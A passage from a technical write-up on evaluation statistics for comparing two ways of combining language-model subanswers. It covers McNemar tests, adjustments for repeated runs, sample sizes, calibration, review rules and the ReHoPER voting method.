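z = (110 − 91) / √201 = 1.34

If the methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the counts don't establish that either is better. But a large difference is unlikely. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points.

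The test has several versions, and the choice between them matters most when there are few disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the traditional exact test gives 0.070. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and here gives 0.039. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, and it detected real differences more often than the exact test.

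### Repeated runs and related questions

If pooling the steps corrects an answer in one run of a question, it will probably correct it in the other two, so the three runs are not independent tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated scores for each question before calculating the uncertainty. Questions about the same text are not independent either. On one reading test with about 16 questions per passage, allowing for this grouping made the margin of error three times as wide.

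An adjusted McNemar test by Durkalski and colleagues handles repeated pairs. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applies it to patients and relatives who each answered several questions. If every question has the same number of runs, and dₖ is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones for question k, the test becomes

z = (sum of dₖ) / √(sum of dₖ²)

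If no question in the Reasoning Consensus experiment produced more than one disagreement, z stays at 1.34. If every disagreement recurred in all three runs, z falls to about 0.77 and the p-value rises to 0.44.

The same caution applies to the method's lead on expert questions. It corrected 58 wrong answers there and made 33 correct ones wrong, for a reported p-value of 0.011. That calculation treats the three runs as independent. If they had only repeated the same results, the p-value would be about 0.13. Across all questions, the method led by 1.0 percentage point in the first run and 0.2 in the second, and tied in the third.

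Repeated runs still reduce random variation. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in that example, because the choice of questions also causes variation. New questions are usually a better use of the budget.

### How many tasks the test needs

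Suppose one order is really right in 55% of the informative disagreements and the other in 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the designer needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

disagreements. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the distance from an even split. In the Reasoning Consensus experiment, informative disagreements made up 4.1% of question runs. At that rate, 780 disagreements require about 19,000 independent questions.

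| True split | Disagreements needed | Questions if 4.1% are informative | Questions if 20% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 19,000 | 3,900 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 4,700 | 970 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | 1,100 | 230 |

With 201 disagreements, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 55-to-45 split, even if all its runs were independent. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. But at this rate of disagreement, a 55-to-45 split would change overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A designer who doesn't need that gain can skip the 19,000 questions and choose the order that is cheaper or easier to check.

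### What to measure besides accuracy

If the final answers are probabilities, the designer should compare Brier scores. The simplest way is to subtract one order's score from the other's on each task, then divide the average difference by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Miller recommends pairing scores this way because hard tasks tend to be hard for both methods, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. The designer should also check each order's calibration separately.

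If someone will reuse the subanswers, the designer can label them right or wrong for a sample of tasks and count how often a right final answer depends on a wrong subanswer. For assemble-first, the count has to cover the subanswers of the participants who supported the winning answer.

The two orders use the same tokens in the test, but one may use more than the other in practice. Recording how many tokens each call uses lets the designer estimate how many each order would use if run alone.

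Measuring how long people take to check an answer requires a separate experiment. In the student study by Parulekar and colleagues, half of the 18 questions had a wrong majority answer, and two students saw each question in each format. A designer could copy this setup and also ask reviewers whether the answer is right, since a format that saves two minutes isn't worthwhile if reviewers miss more errors.

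### Using both results

The simplest combined rule accepts an answer when the two orders agree and sends the task for review when they differ. It catches few errors if both results come from the same subanswers. In the earlier calculation with three models at 70% accuracy, reviewing the few disagreements would catch fewer than one in five of pool-first's mistakes, because in the rest both orders reach the same wrong answer from those subanswers.

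Comparing an assembled answer with a direct answer to the whole question is a stronger check. Madhwal and colleagues tested this within single models. On one set of questions, the comparison flagged 90% of Llama 70B's wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure flagged 37%. The comparison used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer alone. It also missed errors that appeared in both answers. On one harder set, this made it less effective than asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure, and using both checks worked best.

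A second combined rule uses subanswers only to break ties. Reasoning Consensus gained about 22 answers on the 257 tied votes and lost about three overall on the rest, so pooling steps only after a tie would have kept the whole gain. If tied questions use about as many tokens as the others, it would also have cut the average from about 65,000 tokens per question to roughly 18,000, slightly more than the 16,000 for voting. These figures come from the data that suggested the rule, so it needs testing on new questions. Ties also become rarer as the group grows, falling from 13.5% of votes with four chains of reasoning to 5.4% with twelve.

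The designer can also learn how much weight to give each result. When the answers are probabilities, a logistic regression can predict the correct answer from the log-odds that the two orders produce. The two results are usually correlated, so many pairs of weights will fit the first set of tasks almost equally well. A safer method is to try a few fixed mixtures, such as all pool-first, all assemble-first and half of each, and keep a mixture only if it beats the better single order on the second set.

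### Voting after every subquestion

Participants can also give a final answer before they have finished the subquestions. In *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026), a model worked through each problem along six separate paths. On each path, it planned some subquestions, answered one, predicted the final answer, and then planned again. With one prediction at the start and up to ten subquestions per path, a problem could produce up to 61 predictions, and the most common one became the final answer.

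Ahmadnia and Caragea compared this with a vote that used only the last prediction from each path. Averaged over 63 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, voting on all the predictions was right 64.6% of the time, and voting on only the last ones was right 62.2% of the time. Voting on all the predictions was the best method or tied for best in 48 of the 63 combinations.

ReHoPER votes only on final answers, so it is a form of assemble-first in which each participant votes several times. It is not pool-first, because each path writes its own subquestions and the system never combines two answers to the same one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether pooling subanswers would help. It also raises the maximum number of votes from six to 61 and gives longer paths more influence.

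More votes alone don't explain ReHoPER's largest gains over direct answering. One type of puzzle asked models to join the second-to-last letters of six words. Llama 70B solved 17% of these puzzles by voting on 61 direct answers and still 17% by voting on 181, which took about nine hours. ReHoPER solved 69% in about 11 hours.
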